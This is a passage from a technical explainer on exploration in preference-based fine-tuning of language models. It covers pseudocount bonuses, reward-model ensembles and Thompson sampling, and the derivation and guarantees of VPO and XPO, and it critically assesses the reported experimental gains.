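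Since exact counts are of little use for long responses, COPO estimates them with a coin-flip network, a method from *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris, 2023). Each time a response occurs, the method flips 20 coins, records each as +1 or −1, and trains a small network to predict the results from the response's hidden state. The coins are random, so if a response has occurred m times, the best prediction for each coin is the average of its m results. The square of that average has an expected value of 1/m, so averaging the squares over the 20 coins and taking the square root gives about 1/√m, with a typical error of about 16% for large m.

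Lobel and colleagues prefer this to bonuses based on a network's prediction error, because prediction error doesn't indicate how fast a bonus should decay with repeated visits. *Count Counts* and *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, two later papers on mathematical and other reasoning, use the same kind of network.

For text, the result depends on how the network generalises. A network that memorised every response would give each a count of 1, and the bonus would be the same everywhere. A smoother network averages the coin flips of similar responses, so it treats them as repetitions. For a linear network trained with a ridge penalty, the expected estimate of 1/m works out to

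φᵀV⁻¹φ − λφᵀV⁻²φ,

where V now sums φφᵀ over single responses. In well-covered directions, the second term is negligible and the network reproduces the square of the coverage term without storing a matrix. But in a direction with no data, the two terms cancel and the estimate is zero, just where the elliptical bonus is largest. A nonlinear network can behave differently, depending on its initialisation and training. COPO's network has a hidden layer of 32 units and reads the final hidden state, the kind of feature that did worse than averaging in Tuyls and colleagues' tests.

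### COPO's results

Bai and colleagues trained two models for three rounds. In each round, the model wrote one response to each prompt in a new portion of the dataset, always choosing the most likely next token. A small preference model then ranked this response and the two already in the dataset, and training used the best and the worst of the three. Because the responses were not sampled randomly, the bonus could affect the data only by changing the model's most likely response.

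They evaluated the models on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model judges answers against reference answers, with a correction for length. After three rounds, COPO scored 26.9% on Zephyr-7B and online DPO scored 22.2%. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the scores were 35.5% and 33.2%. COPO's lead in percentage points developed as follows:

| Model and data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
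| Zephyr-7B | 5.9 | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2.8 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 20% of the data | 1.7 | 2.1 | 3.6 |

Better exploration can't explain COPO's lead over DPO in the first round, because the starting model generates that round's responses before the bonus has any influence. With the full dataset, the lead is largest in that round. It may come from a difference in training: Bai and colleagues trained COPO with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights, but the DPO results come from training all the weights. They report no LoRA run without the bonus. With α = 0.01, a tenth of the bonus weight they chose for Llama, COPO's first-round score was still 2.0 points above DPO's.

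The gain in the run with 20% of the data looks more like an effect of exploration. The lead roughly doubles over the three rounds, as expected if the bonus improves the data for later rounds, and a smaller dataset leaves more for exploration to find. But this is a single comparison with the same LoRA confound.

On Zephyr, the average response grew from 1,655 to 1,739 characters in the third round. The raw win rate rose by 1.0 point, while the length-corrected rate fell by 0.3 points. Bai and colleagues suggest the exploration term may have caused the growth in length, since a longer response can look novel compared with earlier ones.

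## How do ensembles stand in for the bonus?

DEPO's covariance matrix and COPO's count both measure how much data the learner has near a response. An ensemble estimates the same thing without storing a matrix or a count. The learner trains several reward models on the same comparisons, starting each from different random weights, and uses the spread in their scores for a response as a measure of uncertainty about it. Training brings the scores closer together on responses like those the learner has already tried. On other responses, the differences from the random starting weights remain until the learner collects data there.

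### When the spread equals the elliptical bonus

For linear rewards, the right randomness makes the models' spread proportional to the coverage term √(φᵀV⁻¹φ) of the elliptical bonus. Suppose, as in the earlier linear analysis, that the learner observes rewards y_s = φ_sᵀθ⋆ + η_s, with noise of standard deviation R. Member k of the ensemble draws random initial weights θ_k⁰, each with standard deviation R/√λ. It also adds its own random noise ε_{k,s}, with standard deviation R, to every observed reward. It then minimises

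Σ (y_s + ε_{k,s} − φ_sᵀθ)² + λ‖θ − θ_k⁰‖².

The penalty pulls the weights back towards their initial values instead of towards zero. The solution differs from the ordinary ridge estimate θ̂ by

θ_k − θ̂ = V⁻¹( Σ ε_{k,s}φ_s + λθ_k⁰ ).

With the queries held fixed, the perturbed labels contribute R²(V⁻¹ − λV⁻²) to the covariance of the members' trained weights, and the initial weights contribute R²λV⁻². The sum is R²V⁻¹, so the members' predictions for a response with features φ have standard deviation R√(φᵀV⁻¹φ).

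The next table shows why both kinds of randomness matter. It gives the standard deviation of the predictions for a feature of length 1, with R = 1/2 and λ = 1.

| Observations of this feature | Random initial weights only | Perturbed labels only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

If the ensemble members differ only in their random initial weights, their spread shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n, so after 100 observations it is ten times too small. The spread is zero where there are no data if the members differ only in their perturbed labels. COPO's coin-flip network has the same weakness in its linear form.

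The learner still has to multiply the ensemble's spread by a constant to get the bonus. The last two rows match the earlier two-feature example, where the theoretical bonuses were 1.23 and 0.27. Multiplying the ensemble's standard deviation by 5.5 reproduces those bonuses.

A comparison has only two outcomes, so adding normal noise to it makes no sense. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, instead randomly give each comparison a weight of 0 or 2 for each ensemble member, so each member trains on a different half of the data. For a linear reward with many comparisons, this has the same effect as perturbing the labels. If the initial weights are also random with variance 1/λ, the ensemble's spread is about √(ψᵀH⁻¹ψ), where H is the covariance matrix of Faury and colleagues, which weights each comparison by the variance of its outcome.

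### What changes in a neural network

Training many large reward models takes a lot of compute, so in most ensembles for language models, the members share one backbone, a pretrained language model without its output layer. The backbone turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers called an embedding. Each member is a small network, called a head, that turns the embedding into a reward.

Reward heads on a frozen backbone share the same embedding and differ only in how they map it to a reward. Like DEPO's bonus, the spread in their estimates of the reward gap between two responses is therefore small whenever the responses have nearly the same embedding. Fine-tuning a whole network for each ensemble member removes this restriction, but the members still start from the same pretrained weights and may make the same mistakes.

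The heads must also be kept different from one another. Without a penalty, long training on plentiful data can make their predictions similar even on unfamiliar responses, because the heads have similar architectures and learn from the same examples. Regularising each head towards its own initial weights, with the λ term above, counters this. Another method adds a fixed random network, called a prior network, to each trainable one. The two methods are identical in the linear case, because penalising the size of a trainable correction to fixed weights θ_k⁰ is the same as penalising the distance from θ_k⁰.

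An ensemble's spread before any data arrive depends on the scale of its random initial weights. If the initial heads disagree by 0.1 while real rewards differ by 5, the spread is too small to cover the error. The user therefore still has to know the reward scale, just as the linear analysis requires knowing the bound B.

Because comparisons depend only on reward gaps, they also cannot reduce disagreement about a constant added to every reward. If two heads agree on every gap but one head's rewards are all 5 higher, the standard deviation of each response's reward is 3.5, however many comparisons are collected. This disagreement makes real differences in uncertainty harder to see. Suppose two responses have spreads of 0.5 and 0.1 before adding an unrelated constant with a spread of 3.5. Their total spreads are then 3.57 and 3.54, so the bonus is almost the same for both and has little effect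 on the policy.

*RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, handles this with a penalty on (r(x, y_w) + r(x, y_l))² for each training pair. The penalty is zero when the winner's and loser's rewards are equal and opposite, so it centres each head's rewards without restricting the gap between them. The learner can also avoid the problem by measuring the spread of reward gaps across heads, since each head's constant cancels in the gap.

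### Three ways to use the disagreement

Suppose four heads rate three responses to one prompt as follows:

| Response | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| B | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| C | −2.0 | −0.4 | −1.6 | −0.8 | −1.20 | 0.73 |

The learner can add a multiple of the ensemble's standard deviation to its mean, which imitates the elliptical bonus. With a multiple of 1, A scores 0.71, B scores 1.05 and C scores −0.47, so the learner picks B. Methods for limiting reward-model exploitation subtract the same quantity to keep the policy away from uncertain responses.

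Thompson sampling instead draws one head at random and picks the response that this head scores highest. Here it picks B when it draws head 1 or 3, and A otherwise. It never picks C, because no head scores C highest. Each response is picked about as often as the share of heads that score it highest, and the learner doesn't need to choose a multiplier. Comparisons need two responses, so double Thompson sampling draws a second head, and redraws it until its highest-scoring response differs from the first response. In the example, it always compares A with B.

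The last option is to choose the pair for which the probability that one response beats the other, as implied by each head, has the largest variance across heads. The standard deviation of this probability is 0.15 for A against B, 0.08 for A against C and 0.16 for B against C. The learner therefore compares B with C, although every head ranks C last. This choice may improve the reward model, but it does little to settle whether A or B is better.

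Information-directed sampling, in its usual sense, balances the information a query gives against the reward lost by making it. The variance rule accounts only for the information. It still avoids queries that are merely noisy, because the variance is zero when all the heads predict an even chance, even though the outcome is then as random as possible. It also tends to avoid pairs with very large gaps, because the heads' probabilities are likely to differ little when one side wins 99.3% of the time.

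### Epistemic neural networks

An ensemble is a special case of an epistemic neural network, which takes a random index z as an extra input, so its output is f(x, z) instead of f(x). The variation of the output with z represents epistemic uncertainty. For an ensemble of K heads, z is a number from 1 to K that says which head to use. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2023) also uses a random vector as z, with a small extra network called the epinet. The epinet takes z and the base network's features as input and adds a correction to the base network's output. It has a trainable part and a fixed random part, which acts as a prior network. In the paper's bandit tests, the epinet outperformed large ensembles with orders of magnitude less computation.

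Thompson sampling needs a network that predicts several outcomes jointly, and accurate predictions of single outcomes aren't enough. Osband and colleagues illustrate this with a bandit in which every action but one gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. The remaining action always gives the same reward, but the learner doesn't know whether it is 0 or 1. For any single trial, the predictions for all the actions are identical. Over two trials, the unknown action must give 0 twice or 1 twice, whereas any other action gives one of each half the time. A learner can tell from these joint predictions that one trial of the unknown action reveals its reward. Without them, it has no reason to try that action before the others, so its regret grows with the number of actions.

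The same problem arises when a reward model predicts a 50% win rate. The two responses may be equally good, or the model may have had no relevant training data, and the predicted probability alone doesn't show which.

### An early negative result

Gleave and Irving tested ensembles on summaries of Reddit posts. Each member was a full copy of a 417-million-parameter language model with a new random final layer, and they fine-tuned all of its weights. The learner could request labels for 4,096 comparisons from a training set of about 93,000. For each request, it drew 16 comparisons at random and chose one of them by one of four methods: random choice, how close the predicted probability was to 50%, Thompson sampling, or the variance rule. Over five training runs per method, none of the other three was significantly more accurate than random choice on held-out comparisons.

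To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with labels from a model trained on the full dataset, so they knew the true preference probabilities. They measured the rank correlation between the ensemble's variance and its actual error. A correlation of 1 would mean the variance ranked comparisons in exactly the order of their error. The correlation was 0.25 with 3 members and only 0.36 with 42, even though the ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated. They suspect the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model, and suggest pretraining several models or changing pretraining so that it represents uncertainty.

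This result is limited evidence about choosing responses optimistically, because the learner could choose only among existing pairs of summaries and could not create a more informative pair. The Thompson rule also picked the comparison with the highest predicted reward across different posts, so its choices partly reflected the arbitrary constant in each prompt's rewards. The weak correlation is more general evidence against the ensemble because it doesn't depend on any selection rule.

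### Gains from Thompson-style selection

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, let the learner choose which newly generated responses to compare. For each prompt, Gemini Nano, a small language model, generated 100 responses, and the learner picked two. The ensemble had 10 heads on Gemini Nano's frozen backbone. Each head had two hidden layers of 128 units and was trained with a penalty on the distance from its initial weights. A reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro simulated the human choices.

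The language model itself never changed. To evaluate a learner, they generated 100 responses to each test prompt, selected the one that the learner's reward model scored highest, and measured how often the simulator preferred it to an ordinary Gemini Nano response. They compared four ways of choosing pairs, averaged over five runs:

- Passive exploration, which takes two random responses, did worst.
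- Boltzmann exploration uses a single reward model and favours responses with high estimated reward. It was the best method they found without uncertainty estimates.
- The variance rule, which they call infomax, did very well early on but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling.
- Double Thompson sampling did best. It needed about a tenth as many comparisons to reach the level that passive exploration reached with 30,000.

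The comparison with passive exploration overstates the value of uncertainty estimates, because double Thompson sampling also favours responses with high estimated reward. Boltzmann exploration favours these responses too, so its worse performance is better evidence that uncertainty estimates help. Infomax and double Thompson sampling use the same kind of ensemble, so the difference in their performance comes from the selection rule. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax wastes comparisons on responses that earlier data had shown to be poor, as in the choice of B against C above.

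After training on 40,000 comparisons, the ensemble's single predictions were about as accurate as those of one reward model, but its joint predictions for pairs of outcomes were much better. However, training used only the latest 3,200 comparisons, so the ensemble's spread could grow again for responses that the learner had studied earlier, even though the elliptical bonus would remain small for them.

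Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, also updated the language model. Their method, SEA, samples several responses from the current policy and chooses two to compare. It picks the first by Thompson sampling from a set of heads on a frozen backbone. If the comparisons come from users, who will read both responses, it picks the second the same way. If they come from paid annotators, it picks the response whose comparison with the first has the most uncertain outcome.

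The SEA experiments trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, mostly with annotator-style selection. A fixed reward model supplied the labels. SEA beat passive online training at every size and with three training losses. With DPO, it reached the same win rate with a fifth to a half as many labels.

Their ablations on the 1-billion-parameter model show that this factor has more than one cause. Using the heads to choose pairs improved on passive online DPO. Performance improved again when randomly drawn heads labeled part of the policy's training data, which required no human effort. A variant with a fixed language model, as in Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiments, stopped improving once its reward model had converged. The published loss has a minus sign in front of the penalty for leaving the initial weights, which would push the heads away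 from them. The sign is probably a misprint, since according to the description the penalty keeps the heads close.

Liu and colleagues also compared three selection rules. Choosing both responses by Thompson sampling (double Thompson sampling) gave the best responses during training. The mixed annotator-style rule produced the best final model, and the pure variance rule came second. Double Thompson sampling came last, since comparing two good responses of similar quality gives the policy little to learn from.

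The oracle always preferred the response with the higher reward, so its labels contained no noise. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the results varied more, but SEA still learned fastest and finished highest.

### *Efficient Exploration at Scale*

Asghari, Chute and colleagues report the largest gain in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026). They trained a Gemma model with about nine billion parameters on 200,000 prompts for tasks such as writing, coding and mathematics. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human preferences simulated the choices with Bradley–Terry noise. They used the same simulator to evaluate the trained models on 1,000 separate prompts.

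Their reward model has a main head, 100 fixed prior networks and 100 trainable networks. A member's reward is the sum of the main head, one prior network and the matching trainable network. All this adds well under 5% to the number of parameters. Each step works as follows:

1. For each of 64 prompts, the current policy writes 16 responses.
2. The learner computes the variance of the choice probability across the 100 members for every pair, and submits the pair with the largest variance.
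3. The new labels update the backbone and the main head. The trainable networks then learn from the same labels while the backbone stays fixed.
4. The main head's estimates guide the update of the policy.

This is the infomax rule with a larger ensemble and a policy that keeps improving. It adds no bonus to the reward that trains the policy, so uncertainty affects only the choice of comparisons. Their examples come from before any training on comparisons, when the networks are random and their disagreement mostly reflects how different the embeddings are. For a question about the sentiment of a text, the pair with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral."

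With fewer than 20,000 labels, this algorithm reached the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000, a gain of more than tenfold. But the two algorithms differ in several ways besides exploration:

- The offline version collects all its comparisons from the initial model, whereas the online version collects them from the improving policy and updates both models after every 64.
- The online version trains the policy partly on the highest- and lowest-rated of 16 responses, whereas the offline version uses random pairs.
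- The online version adds a small positive number ε, called an affirmative nudge, to each training signal.

The nudge prevents a collapse in the online algorithm's performance. The policy's training signal for a response is the estimated probability that it beats the other response, minus 1/2. The two signals in a pair would therefore sum to zero, but the nudge raises the sum to 2ε, which gives a net push towards the sampled responses. Without the nudge, performance fell sharply after a number of batches, and lowering the learning rate or returning to an earlier version of the policy gave worse results.

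Asghari and colleagues isolate exploration most closely when they compare their method with their online RLHF algorithm, which uses the same nudge and policy updates but picks two of the 16 responses at random for labelling. They plot a higher win rate with exploration but don't say how many labels it saves, so the tenfold figure can't be credited to exploration alone. Liu and colleagues report a factor of two to five over passive online training, but this includes the effect of labels from the heads.

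Asghari and colleagues also project that their algorithm with a million labels would match offline RLHF with a billion, a thousandfold gain. They fit each win-rate curve with 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b), where n is the number of labels. For the gain to rise from tenfold at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large with exploration as without. The projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest dataset they used. It also assumes that the win rate keeps approaching 100%, but all the curves in Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiments appeared to level off.

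The variance rule's success here seems to conflict with those earlier experiments, in which it did worse than double Thompson sampling. One plausible reason is that 16 responses from an improving policy include fewer obviously poor ones for the rule to select for comparison than 100 from a fixed, weak model. Asghari and colleagues didn't report a Thompson-sampling run, so their results can't show which rule is better in their setting.

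### How well calibrated are the estimates?

*RewardUQ* tests uncertainty estimates without training a policy. It compares an ensemble of 20 heads on a frozen backbone, an ensemble of 8 sets of LoRA weights, dropout in a DPO-trained model, and a Bayesian linear head. The Bayesian head uses √(zᵀH⁻¹z) as the uncertainty of a response with embedding z. H is the covariance matrix of past embedding differences without the variance weights, so this is the coverage term of the elliptical bonus, applied to single responses. The tests used three preference datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and backbones with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

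The main score rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones. The Bayesian linear head did best in most settings but did worse than the 20 heads on one dataset, UltraFeedback. Model size and the choice of starting model mattered most. Both frozen-backbone methods did much better with a backbone already trained as a reward model on about 26 million comparisons. With a general-purpose backbone, they did worse than the methods that also train the model's inner layers. This fits the earlier point that heads can't express uncertainty about distinctions missing from the embedding. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to greater overconfidence.

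Most of the predicted probabilities were reasonably calibrated, with an average error below 10 percentage points. Errors for the upper and lower bounds were typically below 4 points, but the bound error includes only cases where the observed win rate falls outside the predicted range, so a method that always predicts a range from 0% to 100% would have zero error.

The bounds are also wide because the upper bound on a gap uses the highest plausible reward for one response and the lowest for the other. If the ensembles allow two standard deviations on each side of each reward, and the two responses have equal and independent errors, the bounds on the gap extend 2.8 times its standard deviation on each side. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, which is plausible for similar responses, the bounds extend 8.9 times the gap's standard deviation.

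These averages are also weak evidence about the responses an optimistic learner would choose. Bounds can hold for 99% of ordinary pairs and still fail for the rare response whose reward is underestimated, the case in which optimism most depends on them.

### What guarantee survives

A linear ensemble can reproduce the elliptical bonus if it has enough suitably randomised members. It needs many because the spread has to be right in every direction of feature space at once. The deviations of 10 linear heads from their mean span at most 9 directions. With 512 features, all 10 heads agree exactly along the other 503, even if the learner has no data there, so the bonus in those directions is zero whatever width multiplies the spread. A hundred heads still leave 413 such directions. About 2,000 heads are needed to bring the measured spread to between half and one and a half times the correct value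 in every direction.

Far fewer ensemble members are enough for a single response fixed in advance. The standard deviation of 10 members is typically within about 24% of the correct value, and with 100 members it is typically within about 7%. But, as with the theoretical width, these figures don't apply to the response that an optimistic learner selects.

Thompson sampling needs only an occasional member that rates the best response highly enough. Suppose the ensemble's average reward for that response is two standard deviations below the true value, and the standard deviation is correct. A fresh random draw reaches the true value 2.3% of the time, or about once in 44 rounds. Exact Thompson sampling makes a fresh draw every round, but an ensemble reuses the same members. With 10 members, there is a 79% chance that none of them rates the response highly enough, and redrawing among them doesn't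 help until new data change their ratings. With 100 members, the chance falls to 10%.

Liu and colleagues cite a guarantee by Qin and colleagues (2022) for ensemble-based Thompson sampling in linear bandits. The guarantee does not extend to the heads Liu and colleagues use, which are nonlinear and learn by gradient descent. The heads in all three positive experiments also rely on random initial weights or prior networks and learn from the same labels. In the linear calculation, this setup makes the spread shrink too fast, although random training batches may add some variation. That calculation also held the queries fixed, whereas a real learner chooses its queries based on the members' past disagreements.

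The ensemble is also limited to scoring responses the language model generates. In the earlier two-response example with β = 0.01, sampling 16 candidates per round instead of two cuts the wait for the better response from 134,000 rounds to about 17,000, and sampling 100 cuts it to about 2,700. The wait still grows exponentially in 1/β, because disagreement among the heads affects which candidates the learner submits for comparison but not which ones the policy generates.

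## How can a biased loss produce optimism without an explicit bonus?

An ensemble can only select from responses the policy has already generated, so getting the policy to generate unfamiliar ones requires building optimism into its training. A biased loss does this without the covariance matrix, count or set of heads that the methods described so far would need. It fits the comparisons while also favouring reward functions under which some policy could score very highly. The reward estimate therefore stays close to the data where comparisons are plentiful and rises where they are scarce.

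### From a confidence set to a penalty

Write J(r, π) for the KL-penalised objective computed with a reward function r, and J⋆(r) for the highest value that any policy can reach under r. An optimist with a confidence set picks the reward function r_t that maximises J⋆(r) among those with

L(r) ≤ L(r̂_t) + ρ,

where L is the maximum-likelihood loss, r̂_t is the best-fitting reward function and ρ is a tolerance. With N candidates, the earlier likelihood-ratio argument shows that ρ = ln(N/δ) keeps the true reward r⋆ in the set in every round with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million candidates and δ = 0.05, that is 16.8.

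The learner then uses π_t, the best policy for r_t. Since r⋆ was among the options, J⋆(r_t) is at least J⋆(r⋆). Suppose for now that both functions measure rewards from the same baseline. The regret of the round is then at most

J(r_t, π_t) − J(r⋆, π_t) = E[r_t(x, y) − r⋆(x, y)], with y drawn from π_t.

The KL penalties cancel, so the regret is at most the amount by which r_t overrates the policy's own responses. Comparisons involving those responses expose this error.

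A bonus takes the best case for each response separately, whereas the confidence-set learner chooses one reward function for all responses. Suppose exactly one of a million responses has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0. A bonus gives every untried response an optimistic reward of 1, but the learner picks a single candidate function, which gives reward 1 to only one response, and tries that response. Xie and colleagues call the learner's approach global optimism and note that it usually requires solving a constrained problem that is neither convex nor differentiable.

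Replacing the constraint with a penalty gives

r_t = argmin { L(r) − α J⋆(r) }.

This is reward-biased maximum likelihood, which Cen and colleagues trace to Kumar and Becker (1982) and to several papers on bandits and reinforcement learning from 2020 onwards. The minimiser r_t of the penalised loss also solves a constrained problem. It has the highest value among all reward functions that fit the data at least as well as it does. If another of these functions had a higher value, its penalised loss would be lower, and r_t would not be the minimiser. So r_t is the optimistic choice from a confidence set with tolerance L(r_t) − L(r̂_t), which the user controls indirectly through α.

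A linear reward shows how α relates to the confidence width. Near the estimate, the loss is approximately quadratic, with curvature H (the variance-weighted covariance matrix of Faury and colleagues). If ψᵀθ is the promised value, the two learners raise it by different amounts:

- With the constraint, the increase is √(2ρ) · √(ψᵀH⁻¹ψ), a width times a coverage term.
- With the penalty, the increase is α · ψᵀH⁻¹ψ, which contains the square of that coverage term.

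After n comparisons of two evenly matched responses, the coverage term is 2/√n, which is also the standard error of the estimated gap. A learner with α = 100 adds two standard errors after 10,000 comparisons, but only 0.2 after a million. To keep the number of standard errors fixed, α has to grow like √n, and the theoretical results below prescribe a weight that grows like √T.

### Deriving VPO

Value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO), the method of Cen and colleagues, turns the penalised problem into a loss whose only variable is the policy. The derivation has five steps.

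1. The derivation of DPO showed that the best policy for r is π_r, with value β log Z(x) on prompt x. Hence J⋆(r) is the average of β log Z(x) over prompts.

2. Adding a constant c(x) to the reward of every response to x leaves L(r) unchanged, because comparisons reveal only gaps. But it raises J⋆(r) by the average of c(x). The penalised loss therefore has no minimum, since the learner can lower it indefinitely by adding a larger constant to every reward.

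3. To rule this out, VPO considers only reward functions whose average over a fixed calibration policy π_cal is zero: E[r(x, y)] = 0, with y drawn from π_cal. This pins down only the average shift across prompts, which is enough because J⋆ depends only on that average.

4. Every reward function satisfies r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). Averaging both sides over prompts and calibration responses makes the left-hand side zero, so

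   J⋆(r) = −β E[log π_r(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)], with y drawn from π_cal.

5. Substituting this into the penalised loss, and replacing L(r) with the DPO loss as before, gives

   L_VPO(π) = L_DPO(π) + αβ E[log π(y | x)], with y drawn from π_cal.

The term with π_ref disappears because it doesn't depend on π. The calibration constraint also disappears, because every policy is the best one for some reward function that satisfies the constraint.

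The extra term produces optimism by lowering the probability of calibration responses. This is easiest to see when π_cal is the reference policy. The constraint then makes J(r, π_ref) zero, and the formula in step 4 becomes β · KL(π_ref ‖ π_r), which is the improvement over the reference policy available under the reward function. A policy close to π_ref corresponds to a reward function under which there is little to gain by leaving it, while a policy that gives familiar responses little probability corresponds to one under which other responses are much better.

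The term doesn't specify which responses should gain probability. Probabilities sum to one, so any probability taken from familiar responses must go to others, and the DPO loss discourages giving it to responses that have already lost comparisons. Li and colleagues dispute that this amounts to optimism.

Reversing the sign of the extra term gives the offline version of VPO, which is pessimistic and raises the probability of calibration responses. Cen and colleagues prove that the policy trained this way has the best worst-case value over a confidence set whose tolerance depends on α and on the policy being judged. The proof is harder than for the optimistic version because the policy is now chosen to raise the value and the reward function to lower it, so the proof has to show that they reach a saddle point.

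### An example with two responses

Suppose one prompt has two responses, and both π_ref and π_cal produce A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. Let g be the policy's implicit reward gap in B's favour:

g = β log(π(B)/0.1) − β log(π(A)/0.9).

If B has lost all n of its comparisons with A, the VPO loss is

n log(1 + e^g) + αβ [0.9 log π(A) + 0.1 log π(B)].

With no data, only the second part remains. It is highest at the reference policy, where g = 0. As g grows, π(A) shrinks like e^(−g/β), so the second part falls at a rate of 0.9α per unit of g. As g decreases, π(B) shrinks and the second part falls at only 0.1α per unit. The bias towards the rare response is therefore nine times as strong as the bias towards the common one.

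Each comparison that B loses adds a term to the training loss whose slope approaches 1 for large g. While n is below 0.9α, the training loss falls without limit as the policy favours B more strongly, but once n exceeds 0.9α, it eventually rises. The KL coefficient cancels from this condition, so α is effectively measured in comparisons.

However large n is, the loss has no lower limit as g goes to minus infinity, because the data term approaches zero while 0.1αβ log π(B) keeps falling. In terms of rewards, a tenth of the calibration responses are B, so an arbitrarily bad B makes the reference policy arbitrarily bad, and the gain from avoiding B is unlimited. Preventing this would take more than 0.1α wins by B, and more losses by B would not help. To obtain a minimum in general, the user has to bound the log-ratios log(π/π_ref), just as the weights had to be bounded in the linear analysis.

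Suppose, then, that the gap must lie between −1 and 1. The next table gives the loss at the two ends for α = 100, leaving out terms that vanish when β is small.

| Losses by B | Loss if the policy favours B by 1 | Loss if it favours A by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −90 | −10 |
| 40 | −37 | 3 |
| 80 | 15 | 15 |
| 120 | 68 | 28 |

The learner prefers B at first and switches to A after 80 losses, or 0.8α in general. The confidence-set learner, with the tolerance of 16.8 and the same limits on the gap, switches after 39 straight losses. VPO would switch at the same point with α = 48. In this example, α therefore sets how many times an unfamiliar response can lose before the learner gives up on it.

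Cen and colleagues also simulated VPO with 10 actions, averaging over 50 runs. With a suitable α, VPO had lower long-run regret than plain maximum likelihood, but slightly more regret in the first 100 rounds.

### Why XPO draws one response from the reference policy

XPO has almost the same loss. If ỹ_i is a response that the learner sampled from π_ref in round i, the next policy minimises

L_DPO(π) + α Σ log π(ỹ_i | x_i),

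where the sum runs over all rounds so far. This is VPO with π_cal = π_ref and with sampled responses in place of the expectation. The weights have different scales: after t rounds, a weight of α in XPO corresponds to αt/β in VPO.

More importantly, VPO draws both responses in each comparison from the current policy, while XPO draws one from the current policy and the other from π_ref. XPO then reuses the π_ref response in its optimistic term.

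The two-response example shows why this matters. Suppose optimism has moved the policy almost entirely to B, which is in fact the worse response. If both responses come from the policy, nearly every comparison is B against B, which carries no information, so B never accumulates the losses that would move the policy away from it. If one response comes from π_ref, 90% of the comparisons are B against A, and B quickly accumulates losses. Xie and colleagues warn that drawing both responses from the current policy can prevent adequate exploration at small β even when π_ref covers the good responses well. Their guarantee holds when the second response comes from any fixed source or from a random past policy. One weakness of the rule is that comparisons with responses from a poor reference policy are uninformative.

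VPO's regret bound reflects the same problem. For linear rewards with weights of length at most C, it is of order

exp(2C + C/β) · √(κ_cal · d · T),

where κ_cal is the largest ratio of π_cal to π_ref. The proof needs the reward error between the policy's responses and calibration responses, but the data contain only pairs from the policy itself. Converting one into the other multiplies the bound by the factor exp(C/β), because the policy may produce a calibration response that much more rarely than π_ref does.

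With C = 1 and β = 0.1, the whole exponential is about 160,000, and the theorem also divides α by this number. For 10 features, 10,000 rounds, π_cal = π_ref and the unspecified constant set to 1, this gives α ≈ 0.00006. In the two-response example, a single loss by B would outweigh that bias by a factor of more than ten thousand. The theorem's √T regret bound therefore applies to a version of VPO with practically no optimism.

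### XPO's guarantee and coverability

Theorem 3.1 of Xie and colleagues rests on two assumptions. The policy class Π contains the optimal policy π⋆, and every policy in it satisfies |log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))| ≤ V_max/β for all responses. Total rewards lie between 0 and R_max. With a suitable α, the best of the T + 1 policies that XPO produces then has, with probability at least 1 − δ, a shortfall of at most a constant times

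(V_max + R_max) · e^(2R_max) · √( C_cov · ln(|Π|T/δ) · ln²T / T ).

The coverability coefficient C_cov measures how much the responses of policies in the class Π can differ. It is the smallest number C for which a single distribution μ gives every response at least 1/C of the probability that any policy in Π gives it. The learner doesn't need to know μ. For one prompt, C_cov is the sum of each response's highest probability under any policy in Π.

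In the earlier example where passive exploration fails, the class contains only the reference policy and the optimal policy, so C_cov is at most 2. Guarantees for passive methods depend instead on how well π_ref covers the other policies. In that example, the optimal policy produces the better response up to 1/ε times as often as π_ref, where 1/ε is about 520 at β = 0.02 and 270,000 at β = 0.01. XPO's bound avoids this dependence on β because it compares the policies with the best possible μ instead of with π_ref.

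Coverability can still be very large. If the class contains a million policies, each of which always gives its own distinct response, C_cov is a million, and any algorithm would have to try most of them. A language model's policies are presumably more alike than that, but nobody has a practical way to compute C_cov for them. Xie and colleagues also prove a more general version of the bound that replaces C_cov with a quantity related to the eluder dimension. For rewards linear in d features, it gives a shortfall of order R_max · e^(2R_max) · d/√T, ignoring logarithms.

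The guarantee is uninformative at realistic sample sizes. With R_max = V_max = 1, C_cov = 2, a million policies, δ = 0.05 and the unspecified constant set to 1, even the untrained reference policy has a shortfall of at most 1, and the bound falls below that only after about three million comparisons. The factor e^(2R_max) makes the bound far looser for larger reward ranges. Xie and colleagues considered this factor intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model, but Chen and colleagues later removed the exponential dependence by changing the comparisons.

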